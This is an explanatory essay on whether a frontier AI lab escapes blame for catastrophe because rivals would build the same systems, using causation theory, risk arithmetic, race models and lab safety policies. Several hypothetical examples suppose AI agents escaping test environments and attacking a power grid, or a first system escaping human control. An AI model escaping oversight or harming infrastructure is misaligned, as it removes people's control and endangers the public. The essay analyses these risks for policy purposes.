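# When Several AI Labs Could Each Cause a Catastrophe: Causation, Difference-Making and Blame

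## The claim that one lab's restraint changes nothing

Frontier labs are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the most capable level. Many of the people who run these labs or work for them think the technology could cause a catastrophe, such as an epidemic that terrorists engineer with a model's help or an AI system that escapes human control. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent, in an interview quoted in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some want to stop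 training new ones.

The labs continue anyway. Their leaders give several reasons, such as the medical and economic advances they expect, but they also argue from the fact that there are several labs. If one stopped, they argue, the others would carry on and the world would be in the same danger, so that lab has no reason to stop. This is an example of the replacement excuse, the claim that an agent may do something, or is not to blame for it, because someone else would do it anyway. An arms dealer uses this excuse when he says that his customer would otherwise have bought the rifles across the border.

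Philosophers and lawyers knew of this problem long before AI. People usually judge whether someone caused a harm by asking whether it would have happened without that person. This test gives odd results when a second person does the same thing at the same moment, or is ready to do it, and in some cases it seems to imply that nobody caused the harm.

### The argument step by step

Spelled out, the excuse runs like this:

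1. If this lab stopped, others would bring about the same catastrophe.
2. So the lab makes no difference to the catastrophe by going on.
3. Whoever makes no difference to a harm neither causes it nor is to blame for it.
4. So the lab may go on without blame.

Here, an act "makes a difference" to an outcome if the outcome would have been different without the act.

The argument assumes that if one lab held back, its rivals would carry on and produce the same outcome. It also assumes that a lab causes a catastrophe, or is to blame for it, only if its actions made a difference to whether the catastrophe happened. Facts about the industry could confirm or refute the first assumption but have no bearing on the second. Someone can therefore accept that the other labs would carry on and still hold that this lab shares the blame, or accept the second assumption and doubt that the others would carry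 on.

The inferences are also weaker than they look. Even if other labs would cause "the same" catastrophe, it follows that one lab makes no difference only if "the same" is meant strictly. A rival that got there eight months later, or with a better-guarded model, would have caused a later or less likely catastrophe. Each of five labs could also make this argument about the other four, and each might be right about what those four would do, although the five together plainly make all the difference. If all five reason this way, their reasoning helps make the prediction true.

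### Who argues this way

Hardly anyone in the industry states all four steps, and lab leaders usually give only the prediction and leave the rest to the listener. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Dario Amodei writes, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He then applies the same reasoning to countries. He argues that if every company in the democracies stopped or slowed down, by agreement or by decree, authoritarian states would keep going, and he cannot see how anyone would persuade them to stop. He concludes that stopping AI is untenable, and that democracies should deny autocracies the chips they need and use the resulting lead to build more carefully, with common legal rules for the companies. He does not say that Anthropic is therefore blameless.

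Elon Musk came closer to making the excuse itself, using the prediction that AI would be developed without him to justify taking part. He had called AI "far more dangerous than nukes" and later started an AI company. In June 2025, in remarks that *Making Sense of the Death Race* reproduces, he said he had dragged his feet until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not", and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

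A single employee can make the same excuse. *Making Sense of the Death Race* sketches an OpenAI researcher who recognises the danger but earns a six- or seven-figure salary, and who reasons that OpenAI would go on without them and Google would go on without OpenAI. The supplement finds only a little truth in this story. It puts more weight on ordinary over-optimism and on a professional culture that has got used to enormous risks.

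The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee (testimony on openparliament.ca) that the labs are driven partly by the belief that "If we don't do it, somebody else will," along with money and, for some people, a wish to see AI replace humanity. He thinks the lab heads are wrong that nobody can defuse the race, because it depends on huge numbers of chips and the energy to power them, and could not continue at anything like its present pace if nobody could get these. His argument is about stopping every lab at once, and it does not address what would happen if one lab stopped and the rest kept their chips.

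Some statements that sound like this excuse are really about what a lab would lose by slowing down. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Taken literally, that is false. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) observes that the leading labs could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition, profit and a White House that fears losing its edge over China all push the other way. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers, so nobody wants to go first even if everybody agrees that a slowdown would be safer. This explains why a pause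 would hurt the lab that paused, but it has no bearing on whether the pause would lower the risk to everyone else.

Amodei gave some evidence for the prediction in November 2026, when he said that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* (2026) reported. He was explaining why it was a real sacrifice for Anthropic to delay pretraining, the long first stage of training, on its next model by at least six weeks. The remark is also some evidence against the prediction, because a gap of a few months is short but not zero.

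The prediction that the other labs would carry on regardless is also about people who watch one another. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. Had they all acted on it, the prediction would have become false. Eleven weeks later, Axios reported no new laws and no real enforcement, while the models kept getting stronger. This gives the prediction only some support, because no lab had dropped out of the race and so nobody has seen how the rest would react.

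### Four ways for two labs to be involved in one harm

The principle in the excuse resembles what lawyers call the but-for test, under which an act causes a harm only if, with everything else unchanged, the harm would not have happened without the act. The result depends heavily on how the acts combine, as an example with two invented labs, A and B, shows.

In joint causation, several acts produce a harm together and each is needed. Suppose lab A's model can design a lethal virus but cannot work out how to mass-produce it, and lab B's model can plan the production but cannot design the virus. A terrorist group uses both models to start an epidemic. The epidemic would not have happened if either model had been unavailable, so both labs are causes under the but-for test.

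In overdetermination, several acts operate at once and each is enough for the harm. Suppose that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) break out of test environments at labs A and B and attack the same power grid at the same moment, and that either attack would have brought the grid down by itself. The grid would still have failed without A's agents, and it would still have failed without B's, so by this test neither lab caused the blackout. Most people find that hard to believe, which is one reason philosophers and lawyers have devised other tests of causation.

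In preemption, one act causes the harm before a backup act can. This time A's agents bring down the grid on Monday, and B's agents had an identical attack ready for Tuesday. Without A's attack the grid would still have failed on Tuesday, so the test clears A, even though A's agents did the damage. It also clears B, which seems right because B's agents never touched the grid. But the test clears A only if the harm is described loosely, as "the grid fails this week". If the harm is "the grid fails on Monday", A's attack was necessary for it, and the test does not clear A.

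Preemption fits the replacement excuse best. A lab that expects to reach a dangerous capability first, and says its rivals are close behind, puts itself in A's position. Amodei's phrase "nearly as fast" corresponds to the gap between Monday and Tuesday, but with AI the gap may last months, and someone might find a defence in that time.

A threshold harm occurs once enough contributions have been made, whoever makes them. Suppose a country's emergency phone network collapses when AI agents place more than 100,000 calls an hour to it. Lab A's agents place 70,000 and lab B's place 60,000. The network would hold if either lab's calls were removed, so both labs are causes under the but-for test. If B's agents instead place 120,000, B's calls are enough on their own, so A's are unnecessary and only B counts as a cause. If both labs' agents place 120,000, neither lab does. A lab may not know which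 of these situations it is in when it deploys its agents. In all three, the network would still have collapsed if any one call had been removed, so a lab that applied the test to each call separately could conclude that none of its calls caused the collapse.

It is hard to know in advance which pattern a real catastrophe would follow. Labs learn from one another's results and hire one another's staff, so the rival that would supposedly replace a lab may have gained part of its ability from that lab. In that case, the relation between the two labs is closer to joint causation than people who make this excuse assume.

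### Cause, blame, compensation and duty

"Responsible" is a slippery word, and the excuse slides between at least four things it can mean.

A lab can cause a harm without deserving criticism. Thieves might steal its model despite every reasonable precaution and use it in an attack. The lab's work would then be one of the causes of the attack, but the lab may have done nothing wrong.

Deserving blame depends on what people knew, what they intended and what risks they took. People can also deserve blame for their conduct without having caused the harm. In the Monday and Tuesday case, B's agents caused no blackout, yet if B's managers were exactly as careless as A's, it would be strange to think well of them just because A's agents acted a day earlier. Philosophers disagree about how much such luck should count. But the principle in the excuse treats "not a cause" and "not to blame" as going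 together, and anyone who relies on it needs to argue for that link.

A lab could owe victims compensation for a harm that nobody blames it for. The law sometimes makes a company pay even when it was not at fault, as it often does with blasting. But a reckless lab that happened to hurt no one could owe nothing.

A lab can also have a duty to act now, even if it has caused no harm. If B's engineers find a flaw in A's model that attackers could exploit, they should presumably warn A. Lab employees face a question of this kind when they decide whether to help train the next model. The catastrophe they worry about has not happened, so nobody has caused it yet and there are no victims to compensate.

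Being blameless for an act does not make the act permissible, either. A doctor is not to blame for injecting the wrong drug if a pharmacist mislabelled the bottle, but a nurse who noticed the mistake should still have stopped her. So even if a lab could show that it would deserve no blame, it would not have shown that it may continue.

The excuse has some force when a lab is deciding what to do now. If stopping really would change nothing, and would do great harm to the lab and its staff, it is hard to say what anyone would gain from it. Someone who judges acts purely by their consequences will find that decisive. Others will answer that some things are wrong to take part in whether or not one's part makes a difference. This dispute is about ethics, and the but-for test can do little to settle it.

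### "Changes nothing" and "makes things worse"

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment in its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". This could mean either that stopping would change nothing or that stopping would do harm.

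Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe", because the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do the research that makes AI safer. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* introduced this passage as a complaint that caution is futile when nobody else is careful. That reading is natural but mistaken, because the policy claims that pausing alone could do harm, not that it would have no effect.

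The claims that stopping changes nothing and that stopping makes things worse cannot both be true of the same lab at the same time. Marginal risk is the risk that a lab or a model adds to what would exist without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent with the lab in the race. If it would also be 20 percent without the lab, the lab's marginal risk is zero and stopping changes nothing. If it would be 23 percent without the lab, the marginal risk is minus three points and stopping makes things worse. But then the lab does make a difference, a good one, and it has given up the claim that it makes none, on which the rest of the excuse depends.

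A lab that says others would have done it anyway is trying to escape blame, but a lab that says stopping would make things worse is claiming to do the right thing, and has to show it. A surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation on a dying patient defends herself by saying that the operation improves his chances, not that the disease would have killed him anyway. We would want to see her record and know that he agreed to the operation. Most of the people a frontier lab puts at risk have never agreed to it.

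The two claims need different evidence. To show that stopping changes nothing, a lab needs to know how soon its rivals would reach the same capability, whether they would guard it equally well, and whether its exit would alter their plans. Amodei's "few months" bears on the timing. To show that stopping makes things worse, a lab needs evidence that its safeguards are better than those of whoever would take over its customers and staff, and that its safety research depends on having frontier models and lowers the risk from other developers' models. It also needs evidence that these benefits outweigh any harm it does by spurring competition. The size of the gap between labs does not settle any of these points. Anthropic says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so its claim is a forecast.

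Stopping might also make things better by changing what others do. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund think the problem Anthropic describes is real, and they largely accept its reasons for dropping the commitment. But they point out that a pause would have been a credible signal that the company takes the risks seriously, and could have spurred others to act. The same hope figures in the autumn 2026 dispute over unilateral pauses, where a lab stops without a commitment from its rivals. Geoffrey Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) defends a version in which the lab resumes if its rivals do not follow.

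Williams and Freund also infer from Anthropic's reasoning that, if the problem is that no lab can make the industry safe by itself, Anthropic should press harder for regulation than it had by early 2026. At the end of November, Amodei asked Congress to consider giving the government authority to block training runs and releases, arguing that the only way to get every company to comply "is to mandate it in law" (quoted in Axios).

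## What one lab's exit would do to the total risk

Simple arithmetic can test the replacement excuse, the claim that one lab's exit would change nothing. The effect of an exit depends on how the risks from several labs combine, which small models with invented figures can illustrate. Nobody knows the true chance that a given lab will cause a catastrophe, so the useful results of these models are the direction and rough size of the change when a lab leaves.

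### When each lab is a separate danger

Suppose that each of n labs independently has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them causes one is (1 − p)^n, so the total risk is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With five labs at 10 percent each, the total risk is 41.0 percent. If one lab leaves and the other four carry on exactly as before, it falls to 34.4 percent, a drop of 6.6 percentage points.

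The lab's exit removes about a sixth of the total danger, even though its rivals in this example behave as predicted in the excuse. This reduction of 6.6 percentage points is the lab's marginal risk, p(1 − p)^(n−1), the chance that it causes a catastrophe and no other lab does. The lab's total chance of causing a catastrophe is 10%. In the remaining 3.4 points, at least one other lab would also cause a catastrophe, so the excuse is correct in those cases and stopping would prevent nothing.

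If the five labs left one at a time, their exits would remove 6.6, 7.3, 8.1, 9.0 and 10.0 points in turn, although all five are equally dangerous. When labs release models one after another, the order is reversed. Compared with the models already on the market, the first release adds 10 points and the fifth only 6.6, so the fifth looks a third safer than the first. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews AI labs' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they use. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, describe a "boiling frog" dynamic in which each company may reasonably judge its own addition small while the total keeps climbing.

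The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* gives a rougher estimate that, with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should naively be a third to a tenth of the total. It argues that dividing a chance of human extinction by ten or less would hardly make it acceptable. The estimate works when each lab's risk is small. If five labs each pose a 1 percent risk, the total is 4.9 percent, and one lab's exit removes just under a fifth of it. The estimate fails badly when the risks are large and overlap.

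### When only the first system counts

Many people who fear a loss of control think instead that the first AI system powerful enough to escape human control will determine the outcome for everyone, so what later labs build is irrelevant. Suppose each of n labs independently has probability a of building such a system, and the first one built escapes control with probability q, whoever builds it. Then the total risk is q(1 − (1 − a)^n).

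With a = 0.8 and q = 0.9, the risk is 72 percent with one lab, 86.4 percent with two and 89.3 percent with three. If one of three labs leaves, the risk falls by only 2.9 points, far less than a third of the total. With five labs, one exit would remove about a tenth of a point. The excuse is strongest here, because several labs are each very likely to build the system and the first system is equally dangerous whichever lab builds it. But if the three labs left one by one, the last exit would remove 72 points, even though the last lab is just as dangerous as the first to leave.

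These figures depend on q staying fixed. If a lab's exit gave the others time to take more care, q would fall, and a small fall would reduce the risk more than having one fewer competitor would. With two labs left, cutting q from 0.9 to 0.8 would lower the risk from 86.4 to 76.8 percent.

### When one lab is more careful than the other

Labs may differ in how dangerous they are. Suppose a careful lab and a careless lab are racing, and each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If the careful lab wins, its system causes a catastrophe with probability 0.1; if the careless lab wins, the probability is 0.3. Weighting each lab's danger by its chance of winning gives a total risk of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 20 percent.

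If the careless lab leaves, the risk falls to 10 percent. If the careful lab leaves, the careless one is sure to win and the risk rises to 30 percent. Anthropic's claim that a lone pause could leave the world less safe has this form. But a lab with no rival close behind may slow down and test more. If that halves the careless lab's danger, the risk after the careful lab's exit is 15 percent, lower than when both were racing. In this example, the careful lab's exit lowers the total risk only if it reduces the careless lab's danger by more than a third.

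A lab that relies on this calculation has to know that it is the careful one. Williams and colleagues warn that biases may lead companies to overrate their own safety measures and underrate their competitors', and that competitive pressure could make this worse. If both labs believe they are the 10 percent lab, both will stay in the race, and at least one will be wrong. A 2023 essay in Time compared AI development to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. One person thinks that sprinting might break the ice, but that Bob might sprint anyway and would be less careful, and Bob can think the same about him.

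### If the rivals might follow

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that one lab's exit leads all the others to stop too, and that nobody takes their place. The risk after the exit is then 95 percent of what it would be if the others were certain to continue.

| Example | Before the exit | After it, if nobody follows | After it, with a 5% chance that all follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate dangers of 10% each | 41.0% | 34.4% | 32.7% |
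| Three labs, first system decides | 89.3% | 86.4% | 82.1% |
| Two-lab race, careful lab leaves | 20% | 30% | 28.5% |
| The same, but the slower race halves the other lab's danger | 20% | 15% | 14.3% |

A 5 percent chance that the others will leave too raises the reduction from 6.6 to about 8.3 points with five separate dangers, and from 2.9 to 7.2 points where the first system decides everything. In the second case, a lab that treats everybody else's plans as fixed would miss more than half the value of leaving. For the careful lab in the two-lab race, a 5 percent chance is not nearly enough to make leaving a good idea. Unless its rival becomes safer, the chance would have to be one in three.

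A new competitor could also replace the lab that left, in which case the exit would reduce the total risk by less than these figures suggest. Replacement is quick when a rival only has to sign a contract. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and that OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified military networks hours later. OpenAI already had the models, though, and a lab that still had to develop the capability would take longer to fill the gap.

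### What a few months are worth

If one lab's exit meant that a rival caused the catastrophe six months later, some eight billion people would each live six months longer, a total of four billion years of life. People do not usually think that a killer made no difference just because the victim was going to die anyway.

The delay may also prevent the catastrophe by giving people time to find a defence. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each month that somebody finds one that works. Over six months the chance is 1 − 0.98^6, or 11.4 percent, which would reduce a 20 percent risk of catastrophe to 17.7 percent.

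More time is not always safer, however. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, works out when delay reduces the risk. He models a period that begins when AI can automate the programming behind AI research and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The danger at any moment depends on how capable the systems are and how quickly they are improving, and accumulated safety research reduces it. If the labs go more slowly, they know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, but they also spend more time at each dangerous level. If safety research taught them nothing, delay would only add exposure and so increase the risk.

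Gan adds up the danger over the whole period to get a cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−H). His "value of a month" is the amount by which one more month of delay reduces H. In his main scenario, three labs race through the period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, so H is about 1.39, and a month of delay reduces it by 0.083. If all three labs took a month longer, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 percent. If only one lab did, it would fall by less than one percentage point.

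A point or two for a month is a lot when the outcome is the end of civilisation, but the amount depends on the starting figure. Gan takes the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and says his numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. When he starts from 25 percent, a month is worth 0.017, which would lower the risk by a little over one point if all the labs slowed.

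The effect also depends on which lab stops. If the leading lab leaves, it delays the next capability by roughly its lead over the second lab. If the third-place lab leaves, it delays nothing directly, though it may take some pressure off the leaders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an intense race would probably shorten the time left to work on keeping AI under control and draw resources away from safety research. On that view, a trailing lab can still shorten that time by making the others hurry.

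### Three routes to catastrophe

Which formula fits depends on how a catastrophe would come about. Some researchers worry, according to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, that humanity could permanently lose power if just one organisation deployed a highly capable AI with the wrong goals. If the first such system decides the outcome, this is a case of preemption, and an exit affects the risk by changing which lab gets there first, when, and how careful it is. But if systems from several labs could each escape at different times, and an escape need not be final, the separate-dangers formula is closer. Williams and colleagues use it to point out that two models, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of control, could double the probability compared with one. They add that escaped systems might exchange code and strategies, which would make the total higher than the formula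 gives.

Misuse is different because an attacker needs only one good model. If two labs both release models that could guide a terrorist through making a pathogen, and the models are equally capable and equally unguarded, withdrawing one might not hinder the terrorist, because the two releases overdetermine the harm. Williams and colleagues wrote about companies that loosen safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones, but the conditions they list apply to an exit too. An exit makes no difference only if attackers know the other model can help them, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

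One lab's exit can reduce the total risk even if most attackers would switch to another lab's model. Suppose 60 percent of would-be attackers choose lab A's model because it is the best known, and a quarter of those would give up if it disappeared. A's exit would then stop 15 percent of the attempts. It would stop almost none if the attackers already had a free copy of lab B's model running on their own computers and knew how to use it.

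A catastrophe could also build up slowly. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, explores a future in which AI adds to disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and access to weapons, and these harms interact to do much more damage than they would separately. He considers this future plausible enough to study, though he does not claim it is the most likely one. No single release needs to be decisive in such a future, so a lab could easily conclude that its own contribution is negligible.

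Interactions between harms can make a lab's contribution to the total larger than its share of each harm. Suppose five harms each do 10 units of damage on their own and their interactions add another 50, for a total of 100. Suppose also that the damage from each interaction is proportional to the product of the two harms' sizes. If a lab that accounts for a fifth of every harm leaves and nobody replaces it, the separate harms shrink from 50 to 40 and the interactions from 50 to 32. The total falls to 72, so the exit removes 28 percent of the damage. If the lab's customers all moved to its rivals, though, the exit would remove none of it. With products that millions of people use every day, many customers probably would move.

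### Whether labs fail together

The separate-dangers model assumed that labs fail independently, which is hard to believe of companies that train similar systems with similar methods and recruit from the same small group of people. At the other extreme, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all five labs have the same hidden flaw, and otherwise none of them has it. The total risk is then 10 percent rather than 41.0 percent, and it stays at 10 percent if one lab leaves.

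The labs' dangers are presumably partly shared and partly separate. If they are equally likely to be entirely shared or entirely separate, the total risk with five labs is 25.5 percent, and one lab's exit lowers it by 3.3 points, half as much as if the dangers were certain to be separate. So correlation strengthens the excuse, but only to the extent that the shared flaw would appear whichever lab went ahead.

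Labs can also fail together because they depend on the same outside contractors. Several labs had incidents during model testing in 2026, and two of those, at Meta and Google, involved the same testing firm. An error by a shared contractor could affect two companies that built their models quite differently, and if one of them closed, the other would still rely on that contractor. None of these incidents was a catastrophe. They are evidence that some failures have a common source, but not of how often the models themselves would fail in the same way.

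A lab that defends itself by saying that everyone is building the same thing has to accept that a warning sign in a rival's model is also a warning about its own. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this kind of learning. Two firms each decide whether to deploy an AI product now or test it first, and their products' risks are positively correlated. The more correlated the risks are, the more likely both firms are to rush, because a firm whose product turns out safe will then probably face a rival whose product is also safe, and the firm that deployed first wins a larger share of the market.

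Choi and colleagues also find the opposite problem. When tests are imprecise and the products are very alike, each firm may hold back and let the other discover whether the technology is safe. An exit would then deprive the remaining firm of a source of information. But they assume that a firm can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe product after one period, which would be impossible with a system that had escaped human control.

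### Models in which rivals respond

The analysis so far has either held the rivals' level of care fixed or changed it by assumption. In other models, the rivals choose how careful to be, so one lab's exit can change the total risk even if someone is certain to build the technology.

An early example, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e stands for "enmity", or how much they mind losing. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

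Suppose there are n teams, each with safety level s, and no team knows how capable it or any other team is. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk is 80 percent with five teams, 75 percent with four and 50 percent with two. Some team always wins, so having fewer teams lowers the risk only because those that remain take more care.

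The result can reverse when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Only weak teams then take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent, but with μ = 5 it lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 percent. So one lab's exit could in principle raise the total risk even if all the labs were equally conscientious. This happens only when skill matters much more than cutting corners, and the risk is low in those cases.

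Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team chooses once and that the technology is a single prize, whereas real labs compete over a series of AI systems and can watch each other between releases. Later models of AI competition change one or both of these assumptions, and their results differ from one another.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how companies divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, more of them go into speed, and the risk of doom if AGI (artificial general intelligence) arrives goes up. An exit should then help if the remaining firms take over the departing lab's chips and staff, the outcome that people who make the excuse tend to fear. But the model also has a critical market size, above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value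 for them. Giving each firm more resources moves the risk in opposite directions above and below that size, so a transfer of chips and staff can increase the risk in some markets.

Gan's race comes closest of these models to showing the effect of a single lab's exit, because he calculates what happens when one of three labs almost stops. In the 75 percent scenario, each lab devotes half its computing power to making its models more capable. If one lab cuts that share to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. If a common rule held all three labs to 0.06 percent, the risk would fall to 6 percent. Gan concludes that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, only 27 percent of the reduction. That is a good argument for a common rule, but the excuse holds only if the lone lab achieves nothing, and here it removes 18 percentage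 points. Most of that reduction would remain if the other two labs had not slowed at all. His formula would still put the risk at about 61 percent, because he assumes that each lab contributes a third of the hazard.

Rivals won't necessarily slow down in response. In Gan's model, when one lab holds back slightly, its competitors also slow down if the commercial prize is large compared with what each lab keeps whether or not it wins. Their odds of winning have already improved, so they have less to gain by hurrying. If the prize is small, they speed up. The more labs there are, the larger the prize must be for the others to slow down. It must be more than three times what each lab keeps when there are three labs, and more than fifteen times when there are five.

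Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that the danger depends on how far the most advanced firm is ahead of safety research, which progresses at a steady rate. A lab that trails the leader, or is level with it, therefore does not lower the danger by stopping if the other firm continues. This is the excuse's second step, and the outcome depends on what the other firm does, which would also lose all its future profits in a disaster. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and a firm that pauses alone can benefit from its rival's wish to avoid disaster. In between, racing and restraint can each be an equilibrium, so the firms' expectations about each other may decide which happens.

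The same three ranges appear in the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where only unsafe players bear the risk. When players can only be always safe or always unsafe, the only stable outcome is for all of them to be unsafe if an unsafe player's maximum chance of losing its winnings is below about 52 percent. Above about 92 percent, the only stable outcome is for all of them to be safe. Between those figures, either outcome can be stable.

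Information about capabilities has opposite effects in the two kinds of model. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams decide only once, knowing how capable the teams are increases the danger because a leader takes more risks when it can see another team close behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms keep watching each other, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before the other can respond. Real labs seem closer to the second case.

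*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) presents the most pessimistic of the recent models. Two players race for a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner, and a disaster would ruin both, whoever caused it. Tan argues that because the harm from a disaster appears in both players' payoffs, it cancels out when each decides whether to wait, so even an enormous danger doesn't deter them. As the potential disaster grows, so does the range of conditions in which they deploy despite a negative expected value. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

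Tan explains the difference by timing. Abraham and colleagues ask what players would choose before a race begins, while he starts with a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default. The cancellation works only if a player who waits faces the same chance of ruin as one who goes ahead. Tan assumes this, and it is very nearly the first premise of the replacement excuse, so his result is not evidence for that premise. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats both racing and pausing as open choices for two rival states and concludes, more hopefully, that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. In that model, a state in the lead may pause from a position of strength, whereas one that has fallen behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

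## What labs promise and do when rivals do not stop

Formal models give conflicting predictions about how rivals would react if one lab held back. Several labs have partly said how they would react, in voluntary safety policies that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the precautions they promise to take. In some of these policies, the lab reserves the right to take fewer precautions if a competitor does. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed parts of their work while other labs carried on, which gives some evidence of how labs behave in practice.

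### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises to guard against "severe harm", meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the "High" level when it significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" level when it creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

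The clause on competitors comes under the heading "Marginal risk". OpenAI reasons that a careless release by another developer could raise the danger to everyone, and so limit how much its own safeguards can achieve. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability, on these conditions:

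- It has to "rigorously confirm" that the other developer has done this.
- It has to judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It has to announce publicly that it is making the adjustment.
- It has to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to back up that claim.

The clause is narrower than the replacement excuse. OpenAI claims the right to guard a dangerous model less strictly if a rival has already been careless, but not merely because it predicts that one would be. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism as soon as the framework came out.

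Rivals' conduct can also influence OpenAI's decisions less formally. Before a release, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, considering the baseline risk from other companies' models among other factors. The group needs only public evidence of what those companies do. It doesn't have to confirm anything rigorously or announce that a rival's carelessness affected its advice. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasons for major releases, so outsiders might still learn of that influence.

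One part of the framework resists this kind of drift. To decide whether a model is High in biology, OpenAI asks how much it helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. A rival's release in 2026 cannot change that comparison, so it cannot make a dangerous model count as harmless, only change which safeguards the model needs.

The framework leaves unclear what the clause means for a Critical model. OpenAI has to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, but the clause lets it adjust the safeguards it requires, so a halt might be shorter if a rival is careless. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August 2026 it said that it was rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023 (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI's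 *Path to Astra* classed the company's new model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has also published a Frontier Governance Framework on how it complies with Californian and European rules, but it describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

### Where Anthropic's commitments apply

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone at Anthropic who helped write the change, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The post also concedes that Anthropic let people think it had bound itself to pause alone. A critic commenting on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that Anthropic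 could have made the promise explicitly conditional from the start, and that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was a massive change.

Anthropic also had a reason for the change that was unrelated to rivals. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly measures or even a pause.

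In the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic separates its own plans, which do not depend on what other companies do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Its own plans include maintaining its current protections against people who want help with biological weapons. These protections include automatic filters, access controls and measures against theft of the model. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

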